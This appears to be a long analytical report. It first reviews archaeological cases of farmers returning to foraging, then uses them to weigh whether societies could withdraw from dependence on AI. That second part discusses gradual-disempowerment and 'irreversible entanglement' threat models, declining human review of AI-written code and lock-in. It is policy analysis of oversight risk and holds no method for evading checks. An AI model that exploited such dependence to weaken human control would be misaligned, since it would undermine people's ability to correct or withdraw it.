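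They had to date the grains themselves because seeds can work their way down into older layers. Of the crop remains in their study, 19 per cent turned out to date from 500 BC or later. Excavators at Durrington Walls, a large late Neolithic site near Stonehenge, worked carefully, but the only grains they found turned out to be later than the Neolithic.

*Holocene fluctuations in human population demonstrate repeated links to food production* (Bevan, Colledge and colleagues, 2017) uses more than 30,000 radiocarbon dates from Britain and Ireland to track what people ate as they grew less cereal. Wheat declined first, and the hardier barley partly replaced it. Later, hazelnuts and cattle became the main foods among the dated remains. *Did Neolithic farming fail?* describes the people of 3300 to 1500 BC, who built Stonehenge, as largely herders. Britain is therefore a good example of people giving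 up crops but a doubtful example of a return to foraging. Milk and beef may have provided more of their food than hazelnuts did, and the number of dated samples doesn't measure how many calories each food supplied.

Rowley-Conwy, Gron and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Earliest Farming in Britain* that farming there was intensive from the start, so the first British farmers had a lot to give up. Cattle dominate the early bone collections from southern England, and fats in more than 800 fragments of pottery show that dairying was important. Under a burial mound at South Street, excavators found furrows from an ard, a simple plough that people are unlikely to have used on plots they meant to leave after a year or two. Some evidence hints at less dairying later in the Neolithic, so herding may have become less intensive as well.

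Bishop (2015) objected in *Did Late Neolithic farming fail or flourish?* that the importance of cereals varied from place to place, and listed Scottish sites with late Neolithic grain. Stevens and Fuller (2015) replied in *Alternative strategies to agriculture* that only four of the 13 mainland sites they checked had definitely produced more than ten grains, and that three of those dated to between 3400 and 2900 BC. They accepted that people in the Scottish islands kept growing cereals until about 2850 BC. With more Scottish dates added, the decline stretched from 3350 to 3000 BC, and two dates on barley from East Lothian hint that a few people farmed later.

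Bishop answered in *Summed radiocarbon probability distributions from cereal grains* that such totals are not a suitable measure of how much people farmed. Pots from Scottish crannogs, artificial islands in lakes, partly support this. *Neolithic culinary traditions revealed by cereal, milk and meat lipids in pottery* reports traces of wheat in pots from about 3600 to 3300 BC, in a region where charred wheat is almost absent. People could evidently cook a cereal for generations and leave hardly a grain. But that does not explain why grain became so rare across most of Britain while nutshells did not, or why grain later came back. Cereal farming probably declined steeply on the mainland, but no one has proven that people abandoned it completely.

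Bishop also asked why hazelnut dates did not increase if nuts had replaced grain. Stevens and Fuller answer that there were fewer people to eat either. Dates on wild plants fell to 30 per cent of their earlier level and dates on cereals to about 13 per cent. If the two had been equally common before, wild plants would make up 70 per cent of the dates afterwards. Stevens and Fuller estimate from the plant dates that the mainland population fell to about a quarter of its former size. The estimate is partly circular, because people who turned from crops to cattle would leave fewer plant remains even if their numbers stayed the same. But counts that include bone and charcoal show a similar fall, which makes a real decline more likely.

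With so few people, land was not scarce. People had never stopped gathering hazelnuts, so they did not need to relearn it, and they could take their cattle with them. Cereals stayed rare for some 800 years, and by the time they were common again, newcomers from the continent had replaced much of the population. Stevens and Fuller suggest that either custom discouraged cereal growing or the few people who tried it did not last. Herding and gathering may also have been hard to leave once people had settled into them.

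### Population crashes in Neolithic Europe

Britain's decline was part of a wider one. Colledge, Conolly and colleagues report in *Neolithic population crash in northwest Europe associated with agricultural crisis* that the population of north-west Europe rose quickly from about 4000 BC, when farming arrived, to a peak around 3600 BC. It then fell until about 3300 BC and stayed low for several centuries. Early growth in some regions may have reached 1.2 per cent a year, enough to triple a population in under a century. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* describes the same sequence in most regions of the continent, where populations boomed after the first farmers arrived, declined within a few hundred years, and then went through further booms and busts while trending upward.

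Most of this evidence consists of radiocarbon dates, but cemeteries provide an independent check, because they contain a larger share of young skeletons when births are frequent. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* compares that share with the radiocarbon totals. The share dips starting about 1,200 years after farming arrived, which is consistent with a population collapse, but the dip is small enough to be chance. Only the radiocarbon dates show a statistically significant collapse.

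Some researchers find no crash in certain regions. *Tracing long-term demographic changes* estimates that the population of Central Europe and southern Scandinavia rose continuously with no steep fall afterwards, and that much of the increase came in the late fourth and early third millennia BC, when other estimates put north-west Europe at a low point.

The cause is also in dispute. Colledge and colleagues examined crops and weeds from 100 sites and found that cereal production fell as the population did, while farmers moved onto less fertile soils. Poor harvests could have reduced the population, but a shrinking workforce would also have grown less grain. Bevan and colleagues favour climate, because populations in four regions of Britain and Ireland declined together as the weather turned colder, wetter and less stable. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with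 solar activity and climate stability* makes a similar case for Europe as a whole, although Colledge and colleagues note that earlier researchers had looked for a convincing link with climate across the continent and found none. Even if climate caused the decline, it could not have dictated how people responded. Stevens and Fuller argue that islanders in the colder north of Scotland relied more on barley when the weather worsened, while people in England gave up cereals.

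Whether people can return to foraging depends more on how far their population falls than on what caused the fall. If the valley's 400 workers dropped to a quarter of that number, the remaining 100 could all forage. Most survivors of Europe's population crashes seem to have returned to foraging only in part, if at all, and went on farming in smaller numbers.

### The seal hunters of the Baltic

From about 3300 BC, people along the coasts of eastern Sweden and on islands such as Gotland lived largely on seals, fish and pigs. Archaeologists call them the Pitted Ware culture, after the rows of small pits on their pots. Farmers of the Funnel Beaker culture had lived in parts of the same region for several centuries before them, so it was reasonable to think that some of those farmers had gone back to hunting and fishing because sealing was more productive than growing barley so far north.

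Ancient DNA makes it unlikely that the Pitted Ware people as a whole were farmers who had gone back to foraging. People in Pitted Ware graves have some farmer ancestry, but genetically they resemble Scandinavia's earlier foragers much more closely than they resemble Funnel Beaker farmers. Most of their ancestors had probably never farmed. DNA shows ancestry but not how people got their food, so a forager family could still have tried farming for a few generations and dropped it. People must have brought the pigs to Gotland by boat, and researchers disagree about whether they then herded or hunted them.

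Hunters lived for a thousand years on coasts where farmers had been, though few farmers went back to foraging themselves. This required a sparse farming population and plentiful seals, but it did not require any farmers to take up hunting. Johannsen, Laabs and colleagues (2024), in *Subsistence and population development from the Middle Neolithic B*, find that the population of southern Scandinavia later rose to a peak around 2100 BC. By then the hunters' Pitted Ware way of life had disappeared.

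### Maize in the dry American West

The Fremont people of Utah and neighbouring states grew maize, beans and squash for much of the first millennium AD. Farming there ended by about 1300, and the people Europeans later met in most of the region lived on seeds, pine nuts, roots and game. Svizzero and Tisdell count the Fremont among farmers who had to go back to wild food because the land was damaged or the environment changed.

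Not all of the Fremont had depended on maize. Carbon in bones from the marshes by the Great Salt Lake suggests that some people ate a lot of it and others very little, even when farming was at its height. Some may have farmed in good years and foraged in bad ones. A long drought would have ended farming without anyone having to learn a new way of life.

Whether the farmers themselves went back to foraging is less certain. The later foragers spoke Numic languages, and many archaeologists think their ancestors spread across the region around the time Fremont farming ended. The farmers might have joined them, moved away or died out. Svizzero and Tisdell list the Numic speakers as a separate case of reversion, but there is little direct evidence that their ancestors had been farmers.

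Further south, people may have taken up maize and dropped it repeatedly. An archaeologist's short reply in the Breakthrough Institute's *Agriculture Didn’t Plow Under the Hunters* dates the arrival of maize in the American Southwest to about 3,800 years ago and the first lasting maize communities to about 1,500 years ago. In between, on this account, people planted maize when dry weather reduced the wild seeds they stored for winter, and stopped when the rain returned. By 1,500 years ago there were so many people that farmers had nowhere left to forage, so they had to keep farming even in wetter years.

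If this is right, it is the clearest example of population growth making farming irreversible, because the same people in the same region could return to foraging at first and later could not. But the reply is a brief opinion piece that gives no site data, and it understates how committed some early farmers were. People near modern Tucson, for example, were digging irrigation canals about 3,000 years ago. Some communities had probably committed themselves to maize long before others, so the option of returning to foraging may have disappeared at different times in different valleys.

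### The lower Ica valley

People in the lower Ica valley, on the desert coast of southern Peru, destroyed their farmland and so lost their crops. A team led by the University of Cambridge studied food remains from rubbish heaps dating from about 750 BC to AD 900, according to a summary by EarthSky. The oldest heaps held no crops. At that time, people ate land snails, as well as mussels and sea urchins from the coast, eight hours' journey to the west. Pumpkin, manioc and maize appear by the last century BC, and a few hundred years later people were growing a wide range of crops intensively. About 500 years after that, the heaps again contain snails, shellfish and wild plants, but no crops.

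The team attributes the failure to farmers felling too many huarango trees, whose roots had held the floodplain together. The trees had also kept the soil moist and added nitrogen. Once they were cleared, El Niño floods cut into the ground and left the irrigation canals above the water level, and strong winds then stripped the exposed soil. Seeds from the heaps fit this sequence. Indigofera, a shrub that grows in shade beside water, is common at sites from AD 100 to 400 and absent later, while grasses and weeds of disturbed ground become more common.

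David Beresford-Jones, one of the researchers, said that the farmers had "inadvertently crossed an ecological threshold" and could not reverse the change. He was referring to the loss of farmland, so in this case environmental damage stopped people from farming and forced them back to foraging. The damage cannot have left much wild food inland either, but it did not affect the mussels on the coast.

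The heaps cannot show how many people returned to foraging. Much of the valley was eventually empty, so most of its farmers may have left or died while a few lived on shellfish. Beresford-Jones also describes the samples as snapshots of different places and times. Some of the later heaps could come from people who foraged in the valley for part of the year and grew crops elsewhere. The case still matters because it followed intensive farming.

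### From maize villages to bison

Horses made foraging more productive on the Great Plains, because a mounted hunter could find bison herds over a much wider area, keep up with them and carry home more meat. Spanish colonists brought horses to the Southwest, and by the eighteenth century Native peoples across the Plains were riding them. According to the Breakthrough Institute reply, the Hidatsa of the upper Missouri gave up farming to hunt bison when the horse arrived.

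The Cheyenne are a better example than the Hidatsa, many of whom still lived in villages and grew maize in the nineteenth century. In the eighteenth century some Cheyenne lived in earth-covered lodges on the eastern edge of the plains and planted maize. By the early nineteenth century most had moved west and lived in tents, following the bison herds. Travellers' reports, Cheyenne tradition and the remains of a village in North Dakota leave little doubt that some Cheyenne had farmed before this move. Historians disagree more about how far the bison attracted them and how far enemies with guns drove them out.

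Horses changed several of the mechanisms at once. They raised the plains' foraging capacity, so more people could live on bison. Village farmers had already hunted bison on foot every summer, so they knew the animals' habits. Horses were also movable wealth that families owned privately, used in marriage gifts and raided one another for. The hunters thus kept a delayed-return economy with firm property rules, while giving up the fields those rules had once protected.

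Plains hunters who had given up farming still ate farmed food. They traded hides and dried meat for maize at the villages on the Missouri, so their way of life depended partly on other people continuing to farm. If all the villages had turned to hunting, there would have been no maize to trade for and more hunters after the same herds. The Cheyenne returned to hunting for only about a century, because commercial hunters had nearly wiped out the bison by the 1880s.

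### Small groups in tropical forests

The Guajá, who call themselves Awá, lived by hunting and gathering in the eastern Brazilian Amazon when government agents began to contact them in the 1970s. The anthropologist William Balée argued that their ancestors had kept gardens and lost them after Europeans arrived, as disease, slave raids and attacks by neighbours broke up their villages. A garden takes months to produce food and cannot be moved, so people who have to leave at short notice cannot rely on one.

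Balée's evidence that the Guajá once farmed is indirect. Their language belongs to the Tupi-Guarani family, most of whose speakers farm. They also relied heavily on the babassu palm, which grows thickly on land that farmers have cleared and left. If Balée is right, the Guajá gave up gardening but still lived partly on palms that grew because of earlier gardens. But speaking a language related to those of farmers does not prove that the Guajá's own ancestors farmed, and nobody can date the supposed loss precisely. Anthropologists have proposed similar histories for several other foraging peoples in lowland South America, with the same difficulty.

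The Mlabri are a group of about 300 people in northern Thailand and western Laos. Svizzero and Tisdell cite a 2005 genetic study by Oota and colleagues, which concluded that a few people from a farming population founded the group 500 to 1,000 years ago and then turned to foraging. All the Mlabri tested had the same type of mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers, so they may all descend from one woman or a few close relatives. The Mlabri language is related to those of nearby farming peoples. One of these peoples tells of two children whom villagers sent away down a river on a raft, and who survived in the forest and became the first Mlabri.

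The genetic data are good evidence of a tiny founding group, but they don't show what the founders ate. A small band that had always foraged could have shrunk to a few survivors and would show the same lack of genetic variety. Waters disputed the reversion in 2005, and Svizzero and Tisdell regard the question as still open. They mention the suggestion that the founders were too few to farm. That is not convincing by itself, since a single family can plant rice, but it is more plausible if the founders had no seed, no tools for clearing forest and nobody to help guard the crop.

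The Mlabri have also traded with settled neighbours for about 600 years. Medupe, Roberts and colleagues (2023) point out in *Why did foraging, horticulture and pastoralism persist after the Neolithic transition?* that no society today lives purely by foraging and that those who still forage depend heavily on neighbours who do not. A group that exchanges honey or labour for rice can live in a forest that could not feed it all year. The Punan of Borneo have also long collected forest goods for trade. Svizzero and Tisdell list them as former farmers too, but researchers disagree about whether their ancestors farmed.

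If these forest peoples did once farm, they lost the skills of farming, much as early farmers lost those of foraging. A band with no seed or cuttings, and no one left who knows how to plant them, cannot easily return to gardening even when the danger has passed. Its members may therefore go on foraging for centuries, whether or not they prefer it.

### Polynesians beyond the range of their crops

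The ancestors of the Moriori had certainly been farmers. Polynesian voyagers carried taro, yams and sweet potatoes across the Pacific, and around AD 1500 some of their descendants sailed from New Zealand to the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres to the east. The islands were too cold for tropical crops. Svizzero and Tisdell report that people there, like Polynesians in the South Island of New Zealand, gave up farming and lived on the islands' rich marine resources. The Moriori ate seals, fish, shellfish and seabirds, along with the kernels of kopi trees, which their ancestors had brought and planted in groves.

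None of the five mechanisms could keep these settlers farming. The first boats brought few people to an island with no farmers on it. The settlers already knew how to fish and catch birds, because Polynesian farmers had always done both. Nobody had depleted the seals, and the settlers had left behind their fields and any quarrels over them. By the late eighteenth century, about 2,000 Moriori lived on less than 1,000 square kilometres, or roughly five people per square mile. Guzmán and Weisdorf put the typical density of foragers at less than one person per square mile.

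In 1835 about 900 Māori from the North Island arrived with guns, killed some of the Moriori and enslaved the rest. The invaders planted potatoes, which Europeans had introduced by then and which grow well in a cool climate. The Moriori had lived without field crops for more than three centuries, and their way of life ended because they were invaded, not because they outgrew their food supply.

### The cases against the five ratchets

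Each column of the table after the first covers one mechanism that could have kept people farming. Several entries are inferences from thin evidence.

| Case | People to feed | Foraging skills | Wild food | Fields, herds and other capital | Property and rulers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain after 3350 BC | Perhaps a quarter of the earlier peak | Never lost | Hazelnuts still plentiful | Cattle could move | No state |
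| Pitted Ware (probably not former farmers) | Few | Probably never lost | Seals and fish | Little to leave | No state |
| Fremont (perhaps replaced by others) | Few and scattered | Widely kept | Seeds, marsh foods and game | Small fields | No state |
| Lower Ica valley | Unknown, probably far fewer | Unknown | Poor inland, good on the coast | Canals and soil already ruined | Unknown |
| Cheyenne | Few for the area | Kept through summer hunts | Vast bison herds | Horses took the place of fields | Private horses, no state |
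| Guajá (earlier farming inferred) | Very few | Probably kept by part-time hunters | Game, and palms on old gardens | Gardens lost in flight | Escaped from raiders |
| Mlabri (earlier farming disputed) | Very few at first | Unknown | Forest foods, plus trade | Probably none | Outside village rules |
| Moriori | Few at first | Fishing and fowling kept | Seals, fish and seabirds | Crops would not grow | Left behind |

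The first column is the most consistent. In no known case did a dense farming population turn to wild food as a whole and keep its numbers. This is partly true by definition, because a dense population living on wild food would soon stop being dense. It is more useful to compare the populations before they returned to foraging. In Britain, and probably in the Ica valley, many people had lived by farming, and as foraging returned, the population crashed or people left. The Moriori and the forest peoples began as small groups in large territories. The Cheyenne moved into a region where horses let each hunter get more food.

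A rich wild resource helped, but some groups went back to foraging without one. The Moriori had seals and the Cheyenne had bison, but people in the lower Ica valley had snails, and shellfish a day's walk away, and the Fremont region is mostly desert. People in such places went back because farming had become worse, so the wild food did not have to be good. Medupe and colleagues studied 1,188 societies and found that intensive farming was unlikely where rainfall was high, probably in large part because of pests, disease and waterlogged soil. The Guajá, Mlabri and Punan all live in wet tropical forest, where they may have lost less by giving up crops than they would have in a dry river valley. The study supports this only indirectly, because it covers where other ways of life persisted, not where people returned to them.

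Fewer of these groups than one might expect had depended only partly on crops. The Fremont, the early maize growers of the Southwest and the Cheyenne, who had always hunted, fit that description. The Polynesians and the people of the Ica valley, who went back after a period of intensive farming, had relied on crops more heavily. So had the first British farmers, if Rowley-Conwy and colleagues are right about them. Heavy dependence did not rule out a return to foraging when something else removed the people or the crops, but it probably made the return more deadly.

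Groups that depended only partly on farming may also have returned to foraging far more often than the table suggests. If a community with the kind of mixed economy that Smith describes in *Low-Level Food Production* dropped its few crops, little else would change, and archaeologists could easily miss the shift.

### Crashes that did not lead back

Low population density alone was not enough to send farmers back to wild food. Bevan and colleagues identify three large falls in population in Britain and Ireland, and people responded differently each time. During the Neolithic fall, they turned to hazelnuts and cattle. After about 1000 BC, they grew less wheat overall and relied more on barley, animals and possibly hazelnuts, although farmers in south-east England grew proportionally more wheat. In the fall between about 1270 and 1450, which included the Great Famine and the Black Death, they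 changed their crops and livestock but kept farming.

Population explains much of the difference. England had perhaps two and a half million people after the Black Death, or about 19 per square kilometre. That is nearly fifty times the upper limit that Guzmán and Weisdorf give for foragers, so even after falling by half, the population was far too large to feed by foraging. The other mechanisms were also much stronger by then than in the Neolithic. Landlords and courts controlled the woods and game, farmers had cleared most of the land, and few people could have lived by hunting and gathering all year. This case cannot show which of these obstacles would have been enough alone.

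It is harder to explain why farmers did not return to foraging where populations were small and forest was plentiful, as in early Neolithic Scandinavia. There is no sign that most farmers there tried to live on wild food, and they may have preferred to farm.

### Returns that left no trace

The known cases are a biased sample, because archaeologists are much more likely to notice a return to foraging that lasted. Suppose 100 groups left farming, and 90 of them starved or went back to their fields after two years, while ten lived on wild food for 300 years. The 90 would have foraged for a total of 180 years and the ten for 3,000, so about 94 per cent of the remains would come from the ten that succeeded. The known cases therefore cannot show how risky it was to leave farming.

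Some successful returns to foraging are missing from the archaeological record too. A family that left a village and joined a foraging band would soon have been impossible to tell apart from its new neighbours. When a whole community gave up crops, its later camps might look like those of people who had never farmed, especially if nobody had found the earlier village. Without DNA or a written record, archaeologists can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that foragers who moved into empty farmland were farmers who had given up farming.

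These biases affect the count of returns to foraging more than they affect the link between returns and low population. If everyone in a crowded valley had gone back to foraging and survived, the evidence would be hard to miss, because the remains of a large farming settlement would be followed by equally dense remains of people living on wild food. Archaeologists have excavated many large farming settlements and have not found that sequence. The attempts most likely to be missing from the record are small ones, by households or bands that left farming while the woods could still feed them.

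## Output, infrastructure and institutions that come to depend on AI

Some writers on artificial intelligence expect people to become unable to give it up, as farmers could not give up farming once their populations outgrew the wild food supply. Firms and governments hand work to AI systems because it saves time or money, and these writers think they will one day be unable to take it back. Withdrawal here means ceasing to use AI for a function that has come to rely on it. A firm that started using a chatbot last month can withdraw by cancelling a subscription. Whether it could still withdraw after ten years, or whether a whole economy could, depends on what else has come to rely on the AI by then.

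### The claim that reliance will become permanent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an "irreversible entanglement" with AI. Firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions lose to firms that allow it, and AI-run operations then set a pace that people can match only with more AI. Eventually nobody can separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI "without risking collapse", and people have lost the skills to run them. The paper compares this to dependence on power grids, which a country cannot shut off without immense cost. It adds that an army without AI would be no match for one that had it.

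This short passage contains all four claims people make when they call farming irreversible. If markets would collapse, withdrawal is impossible at the present scale. A country can shut off its grid, but it will suffer terribly. An army that gives up AI alone will lose, though two armies could manage if both gave it up. People who have lost skills can relearn them slowly. Hendrycks and colleagues offer no measurements to show which case applies. Although they think AI would be hard to live without, they also argue that states could fairly easily stop a rival's AI project by hacking it or striking its data centres.

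*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on people's influence than on output. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed people's work. For over a century, about 60 per cent of national output in the United States has gone to pay for labour. If AI did the work, firms would no longer need their workers' goodwill, and a government that taxed AI profits would no longer need its citizens' labour. People might then want to withdraw from AI but lack the power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues describe this loss of influence as "effectively irreversible". Their argument is about incentives and depends on AI replacing most human work.

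Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024), at the Stockholm Resilience Centre and other institutes, tried to judge how far such traps have advanced. Their paper, *Evolution of the polycrisis*, lists 14 global traps, each of which began as something useful. One is "technological autonomy", the risk that reliance on automation will backfire if the systems stop serving human needs. The researchers divide a trap's development into four phases: it starts, it spreads across the world, it does harm that people overlook, and it becomes very hard to leave. They think 12 of the 14 may have reached the last phase, but they put technological autonomy in the second or third and say it is growing.

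Three of the researchers made these ratings, with input from their co-authors, and present them as a first step. The ratings also predate most of the AI tools now in use. The researchers expect this trap to close through permanence, meaning that people seldom lose a technology once they have invented it. Permanence is a weak reason to expect dependence, because a technology can survive without everyone depending on it. Scottish islanders, for example, went on growing cereals for centuries while most people on the British mainland did without them.

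Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish the legal right to stop using an AI system from the practical ability to do so. An organisation may have full authority over a system and access to its off switch, yet have no other way of doing the work. They would ask "whether delegation remains reversible in practice". Switching off one machine may also fail to stop a wider process if other copies keep running or people have already acted on its output. But they don't treat dependence as inevitable. Independent fallback systems, staff who still know the work and rehearsed switchover procedures all make stopping easier. An office can test for these by turning off its AI for a day and seeing which work stops.

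*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a simulation in which human institutions lose the capacity to recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with some safeguards. The equations assume that a point of no return exists, so the result cannot be evidence for one.

### Resistance to AI

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual accounts such as Kulveit's show a society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition, and that their feedback loops only make things worse. People have often fought new technology. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising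 than the machine-breakers were. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to take different paths, in which case people are unlikely to lose their influence everywhere at once.

The history of farming supports him on this. Some bands refused to farm, the Cheyenne left their maize fields to hunt bison, and people in Britain stopped growing most of their cereals while people elsewhere in Europe kept growing theirs. An account that included only the steps towards farming would leave out all of these cases.

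His examples are less helpful for judging whether people can reverse a change once they rely on it. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and they were resisting machines that had not yet fully replaced them. Conflict could even strengthen reliance. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", people whose jobs and profits depend on AI and who would defend it against its opponents. Kulveit and colleagues had also considered whether people would notice the danger and organise to stop it, but they feared that companies enriched by AI would use their money to sway governments and public opinion. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the slide is inevitable, but they do not show how hard it would be to reverse.

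### Output that people cannot match unaided

Farmers could not go back to foraging once there were more people than wild food could feed. The closest parallel with AI is work that has grown beyond what people could do without AI. Software is a good place to look for this because programmers record every change they make.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before merging. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. If the company lost its AI, nothing else changed and developers returned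 to their old pace, they would open about 52 per cent fewer pull requests.

That figure credits AI with everything that changed over the period. He and colleagues also made narrower comparisons, which give smaller losses.

| Comparison | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it | Loss if AI's contribution disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 with early 2025 | 2.09 | 52 per cent |
| Each developer before and after adopting AI | 1.72 | 42 per cent |
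| The same, allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given month | 1.46 | 32 per cent |
| Adopters with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI | 1.14 | 12 per cent |

The researchers prefer the third estimate. The last is probably too low, because it averages in developers who had only just started using AI and attributes much of the rise in early 2026 to other causes. A loss of about a third is therefore a reasonable guess for this company. The loss would probably be smaller elsewhere, because this company paid for unlimited AI use and encouraged staff to experiment. The size of AI's effect also remains uncertain, because developers chose when to start using it.

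The share of work that AI does is a poor guide to what people would lose without it. By April 2026 the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-authored. Without those, each developer would have about four a month, but its developers managed 21 a month before most of them used AI. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its AI model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Even if this self-reported figure is right, Anthropic would not necessarily lose four-fifths of its output without Claude, because its engineers would write some of that code themselves.

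Most software projects rely on AI less than these two companies do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. By the end of the period studied, 17 per cent of pull requests showed signs of AI use. The true share must be higher, since some AI-written code leaves no trace.

A single software company that lost its AI could replace the lost output by hiring. The company that He and colleagues studied would need 46 per cent more developers, on the preferred estimate. If every software company lost its AI and tried to do the same, there would not be enough developers to hire. Similarly, the valley's 320 farmers could not all go back to the woods, though any one of them could have done so with almost no loss.

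People can give up AI and accept lower output unless they have come to depend on the extra output. Farmers could not go back to foraging because they had more children to feed with the extra food. Software can use up extra work in a similar way, since someone has to repair it, secure it and adapt it to other programs. Suppose a company has 100 developers who can each make 20 changes a month without AI, and every 5,000 lines of code need one change a month in upkeep. With 4 million lines, upkeep takes 800 of the 2,000 changes. The company then adopts AI, doubles its output to 4,000 changes, and lets its software grow to 12 million lines, which need 2,400. Once the software passes 10 million lines, the developers can no longer maintain all of it without AI.

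These numbers are invented, but the real company's code did grow, from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million between 2024 and 2026. Nobody has measured how much upkeep the new code needs. The invented company could delete a sixth of its software and be left with an amount its developers could maintain. Some customers would complain, but a village could not have returned to foraging without people starving.

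### Code that nobody has read

Farmers also changed the land around them, often leaving less wild food for anyone who wanted to return to foraging. AI may be changing software in a comparable way. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person other than the author fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. If an AI had also written any of the changes that no other person reviewed, perhaps nobody had read those changes closely.

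The code seems to have worked, since developers undid merged changes no more often than before. But if the company lost its AI, its output would drop, and its developers would also have to maintain code they had neither written nor studied.

*Comprehension Audits* also found less human review as signs of automation increased. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors differently, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

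Some of the damage would repair itself. The company's pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. If each developer's output fell by half, pull requests would drop to about 1.5 times their earlier number, and each reviewer would have roughly the old workload again. The unread code would remain, but people could read or replace it in months or years if they still had the skill.

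### Data centres beside terraces

Four technology companies planned to spend 77 per cent more on buildings and equipment in 2026 than in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Much of this spending pays for data centres that run AI. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that data centres will need between 171 and 219 gigawatts of power in 2030, compared with about 60 in 2023. AI could account for around 70 per cent of their capacity.

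AI infrastructure is an enormous stock of fixed capital, but it does not last as long as a stone terrace. Large cloud companies write off their servers over about five or six years. Suppose a server costs 100 and lasts five years. Leaving interest aside, a company will buy it only if it expects the server to earn more than 20 a year after paying for power and staff. Once the company owns the server, it will keep it running as long as it earns anything after those expenses. If the server earns between 0 and 20 a year, the company will keep using it but would not buy another, just as a farmer would work an inherited field that was not worth clearing.

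After five years, a company has to decide again whether to replace its AI servers. If companies stopped buying servers now, most of those they bought in 2026 would be worn out or obsolete by about 2032. The buildings and power lines would last for decades, but they could serve other kinds of computing. Investment in AI therefore makes withdrawal expensive for a few years at a time, and it stays expensive only if companies keep investing.

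Most of this capital also belongs to suppliers, which gives them a reason to sell AI cheaply and to oppose limits on its use but ties their customers much less. The company in the study by He and colleagues changed suppliers within months, though it did not give up AI. It phased out its first AI coding tool, Cursor, in February 2026, after most of its developers had moved to Claude Code.

A stronger reason for customers to stay is that AI is cheap compared with their staff. In April 2026 the company spent $856 a month on Claude Code for each developer who opened pull requests, up from $42 the previous July. On the preferred estimate, AI accounted for about 14 of each developer's 44 pull requests, so each extra one cost about $61. If we assume, for illustration, that a developer costs $15,000 a month, each unaided pull request used to cost about $700. The price of AI could then rise more than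 elevenfold before an extra pull request cost as much as an unaided one did. This comparison leaves out the time people spend reviewing the extra pull requests, some of which may be worth little. Still, a moderate price rise would probably not lead such a company to stop using AI.

### Lock-in among firms and states

The economist Brian Arthur showed that a technology can become more attractive as more people adopt it, because users learn from one another, products work better together and larger-scale production lowers costs. So even an inferior technology can survive, because nobody gains by being the only one to switch. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) applies this idea to AI.

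Suppose 40 insurers can each handle claims with staff or AI. Staff are worth 10 to an insurer and AI is worth 8. Each method is also worth up to 4 more, in proportion to the share of insurers that use it, because forms, software and training are designed for the most common method. Each insurer would get 14 if all used staff and 12 if all used AI. Once all use AI, though, an insurer that switches back to staff on its own gets only about 10. Eleven would have to switch back together before the rest had a reason to follow. In the village where 40 households respected private property, it also took eleven to restore sharing.

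Hila thinks reliance on AI can also be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by doing what leaves everyone worse off. In his model, people hand more work to AI and check less of it as long as the results seem good enough. Each choice is sensible for the person making it, but standards of evidence fall for everyone.

In an invented example, ten analysts share a set of files, and each could spend three hours a week checking what AI has added. For each analyst who doesn't check, all ten lose half an hour a week to the resulting errors. Checking takes an analyst three hours and saves that analyst only half an hour, so nobody does it, and each loses five hours a week to errors. If they all checked, each would lose only the three hours spent checking.

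The two cases need different remedies. Once enough insurers have gone back to using human staff, each has its own reason to keep doing so. An agreement among the analysts is less stable because each would gain by quietly breaking it, so they need a rule and someone to enforce it. Hila argues that professional norms and institutions can provide both. His model is theoretical, and researchers would need data on how people check AI's work to find out which case is more common.

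Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight of AI to lose out to competitors that don't. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace. Those skills can then become scarce before AI can do the work. Competition does not always favor less oversight, however. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that legal liability and the value of a reliable product can reward firms for being careful.

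This problem is harder for states, since no court can hold them to an agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt to AI development because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the halt. Each state would suspect the others of continuing in secret and, unable to check, would continue too. A state that stopped alone would run a risk similar to that of a village that let its population fall while its neighbours kept theirs.

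### Outages, reversals and pauses

Times when people have had to do without AI provide some evidence about the effects of losing access to it. The shortest have been service outages, such as the one on 10 June 2025, when OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT was partly unavailable for more than ten hours. People could postpone most tasks for that long or switch to a rival service, so an outage of a few hours mainly shows which jobs have no fallback.

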